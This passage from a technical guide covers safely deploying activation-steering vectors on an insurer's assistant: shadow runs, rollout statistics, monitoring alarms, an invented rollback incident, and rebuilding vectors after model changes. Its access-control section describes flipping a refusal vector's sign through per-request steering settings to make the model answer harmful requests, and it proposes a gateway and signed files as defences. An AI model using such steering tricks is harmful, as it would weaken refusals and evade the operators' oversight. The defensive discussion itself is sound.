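In a shadow run, the company sends copies of live messages to the steered version and discards its replies. The engineer can then measure speed, trigger rate and tool-call errors under real traffic without affecting customers. The copies need their own cache salt so that steered blocks don't reach live conversations. The steered version's tool calls have to go to a test copy of the claims system, or the same claim might be filed twice.

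A shadow run can't show how a steered conversation develops, because customers see and respond to only the unsteered replies. To see that, she needs to steer a small share of real conversations, say 5%. She should select them by customer, not by message, so that nobody's assistant changes tone mid-conversation.

At 10,000 messages a day, 5% is 500. If customers normally complain about 0.4% of messages, she can expect two complaints a day from this group. Four or more would occur by chance about one day in seven, so one such day is weak evidence of a problem. Over two weeks she would expect 28 complaints, and 45 would be hard to explain by chance. She should compare the group with the other 95% of customers over the same two weeks, since a storm can raise complaints for everyone.

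She also needs a switch that turns the vector off without restarting the engine. The switch has to change the cache salt at the same time, so that later turns of a conversation don't reuse cache blocks computed with the vector on. With the vector off, only the prompt would control formality. The prompt alone narrowly missed her limit, but it is acceptable for an afternoon.

Turning the vector off fixes only the problems it causes. A rollback restores everything in an earlier record, including the weights and the prompt, so the company has to keep those files. Each set of weights can take up to 16 gigabytes.

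### What to monitor

These are possible alarms for the insurer, with invented values:

| Signal | Usual value | Alarm | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies below 70 for formality | 6 of 200 graded each day | 13 or more | A vector or prompt that has stopped working |
| Tokens moved by the floor | 11% | Over 20% for 15 minutes | A change in the model, prompt or messages |
| Unreadable tool calls | 1 in 200 | 5 or more in 200 | Damage to structured text |
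| Trigger firings | 199 a day | Under 157 or over 241 | Different requests, or a faulty trigger |
| Refusals on 200 fixed harmful requests, weekly | The number at release | Three or more fewer | Weaker refusals |
| Complaints | Each customer group's own rate | Twice that rate over two weeks | Harm to a small group |

The limits are a compromise between missed problems and false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, the first alarm will go off about once every four months.

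The software has to measure the projection onto the vector before applying the floor. Afterwards, every projection is at least 2.5, so the measurement would look normal even if the model had changed. Suppose four tokens have projections of 3.1, 2.9, 2.2 and 3.4. The floor raises one of them by 0.3. If a change to the model lowers every projection by 0.7, they become 2.4, 2.2, 1.5 and 2.7. The floor now raises three of them by a total of 1.4, more than four times as much as before. The replies may read just as formally while the side effects grow.

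The projection and the grader's scores are most useful together. If projections fall but scores stay steady, the floor is probably compensating. If scores fall while projections stay the same, the vector may no longer track formality in this model, and raising the floor is unlikely to help.

The trigger can also become less accurate without the number of firings changing. Of the usual 199 firings, about 150 are correct and 49 are false alarms, but the total would be the same if 100 were correct and 99 were false alarms. A colleague should therefore read 50 of the flagged messages each day. Normally about 38 of them would be requests for legal advice, but after such a change only about 25 would be.

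Missed requests are harder to find. The trigger doesn't fire on roughly 9,800 messages a day, and about 50 of these are missed requests, so a random sample of 200 would contain one on average. The colleague can instead read messages that scored just below θ. Some missed requests may score far below θ, so the colleague can also search the assistant's replies for phrases such as "small claims court".

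Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If 4% of customers write in Polish and the formality of their replies falls by 20 points, the overall average falls by only 0.8 points. Yoo and colleagues found that a floor calibrated in English didn't suit other languages, so the insurer should report every signal by language.

### An incident, from alarm to rollback

This example is invented. At 09:00 on a Tuesday, a colleague deploys a version of the model fine-tuned to fill in claims forms more accurately. The new version has the same name as the old one, and the startup check compares only names, so the engine continues to apply the control vector formality-v3.

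At 09:15 an alarm goes off because the floor is moving activations on 46% of tokens instead of 11%. The engineer checks the other signals and finds that replies are slightly more formal than usual, too small a change to set off the formality alarm. But the script that checks tool calls has found unreadable dates in 9 of 120 claim lookups.

At 09:22 she turns the vector off and changes the salt. None of the next 90 lookups fail. If the failure rate were still 7.5%, the chance of that would be less than one in a thousand. The vector was therefore part of the cause, at least in combination with the new weights.

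At 09:50 she restores the previous record in full rather than leaving the vector off, because nobody has tested the fine-tuned model with this prompt and no vector. By 10:00 the floor is moving 11% of tokens again. She uses the logs to find the customers whose lookups failed, and a colleague looks up their claims by hand.

That afternoon she runs her contrastive pairs through both models. Fine-tuning has lowered the average projection of formal replies from 3.1 to 2.4, which is below the floor, so the software had been pushing replies that were already formal enough. She builds a new vector on the fine-tuned weights, and its cosine similarity to the old one is 0.93. Lowering the old floor by 0.7 might have worked, but it would have required the same tests. She sets a new floor, repeats the tests and releases the new vector as formality-v4, starting with a shadow run. She also makes the startup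 check compare hashes.

The team had skipped the shadow run that morning because it considered the fine-tune a change to the model, not to the vector. A change to any item in the record should go through the same release steps.

### When to rebuild

Reusing a control vector on a fine-tuned copy of its model is risky because the vector is still the right size, so a mismatch is easy to miss. With a different model, the mismatch is often obvious. Ramp's first model, Qwen 2.5 7B, has 3,584 numbers per activation, and its second, Gemma 3 27B, has 5,376, so the software couldn't add a vector built on one to the other.

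Ramp Labs also had to find new layers and strengths after the move. It generated 1,280 replies to test eight sets of layers at five strengths, using four concepts and eight prompts. Steering five evenly spaced layers produced no unusable replies, even at the highest strength, 0.75, while steering 12 consecutive late layers made 83% of replies unusable at 0.55. Ramp attributes the better result to the five layers' attention, which covers the whole context, but the two settings also differ in how many times the software adds the vector.

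The models also failed differently when Ramp steered them too strongly. Qwen switched to Mandarin mid-reply, while Gemma repeated itself in English. An alarm that checks the language of each reply would have caught only the first kind of failure, so an engineer who changes models should look for new failures as well as the old ones.

There is less evidence about versions of the same model. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic repeated its tests on an earlier snapshot from training. Steering increased misbehaviour more in the snapshot than in the final model, in some cases to above Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. The snapshot had also behaved slightly worse before steering, so this isn't a clean test of whether vectors carry over. Still, it suggests that engineers can't assume an intervention will have the same effect after more training.

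| Change | Risk to the old vector | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | Usually doesn't fit | Build a vector, find a layer and strength, run all tests |
| Fine-tuned copy | Fits, but its effect is unknown | Rebuild from the saved pairs, reset the limits, run all tests |
| New quantisation | The floor and θ may be off | Reset the limits, run all tests |
| New system prompt or template | Activations shift | Compare projections, reset the limits if needed, run all tests |
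| New language or customer group | The floor may not suit it | Calibrate and test on that group's messages |

Rebuilding a control vector from saved pairs takes 300 forward passes, so the engineer may as well do it every time the weights change. Testing the new vector takes much longer. This repeated work weakens the case for control vectors at companies that change models often, and Goodfire noticed in 2024 that its customers valued moving quickly to newer models. A company that used a prompt instead would also have to test it again after each move, but it wouldn't have to rebuild the prompt or wait for a steering plug-in to support the new model.

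### Who may change the vector

Because *vLLM Hook v1* accepts steering settings with each request, anyone who can send requests straight to the engine can change the assistant's behaviour. Reversing the sign of a refusal vector, for example, pushes the model toward answering requests it should decline. The insurer can prevent this by routing all traffic through a gateway that deletes any steering settings from a request and inserts the approved release. The engineer may propose a new strength, but a second person should review the test results before approving it.

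According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company also restricted what users could steer by removing features associated with harmful content before it released Ember, though safety researchers could ask for access to them.

The vector file needs protection as well, because replacing 8 kilobytes can change every reply. The person who approves a release can sign the file with a secret key, and the engine can reject any file whose signature doesn't match. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the file since approval, but not that the vector works well. The file should also be in a format that can hold only numbers, since files in some older formats can run code when opened.

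Since the broker's customers share a model, the gateway should choose the vector and the salt based on the login of the company sending the request, never on anything in the message. Each company's logs and complaint figures should also be separate.

The log should contain the full prompt, the reply, the release, the sampling settings and random seed, the trigger's score, and the projection for each token, so that an auditor can reconstruct an answer. Storing complete activations would be excessive. At 8 kilobytes per token, 10,000 replies a day of 150 tokens each would take about 12 gigabytes for a single layer, while the projections would take about 3 megabytes. Activations also carry information about what the customer wrote, so the company would have to protect them like the messages. The log needs the original reply because a rerun may differ by a few words due to batching, even if everything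 else was recorded.

Whether the company should tell customers depends on what the vector changes. Companies rarely tell customers about a system prompt that asks for formal replies, and a vector with the same purpose hardly needs a notice either. Disclosure matters more when steering affects what a customer gets. Goodfire gave the example of a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that the customer is angry. Customers who stay polite would pay more without knowing why, and many would object if they found out.

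Some designs let users set the steering strength. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype in which users can, for instance, move recommendations from budget toward luxury. The insurer has no reason to offer a slider for formality, but it should tell customers that the assistant doesn't give legal advice, so that someone with a real dispute knows to ask a solicitor.
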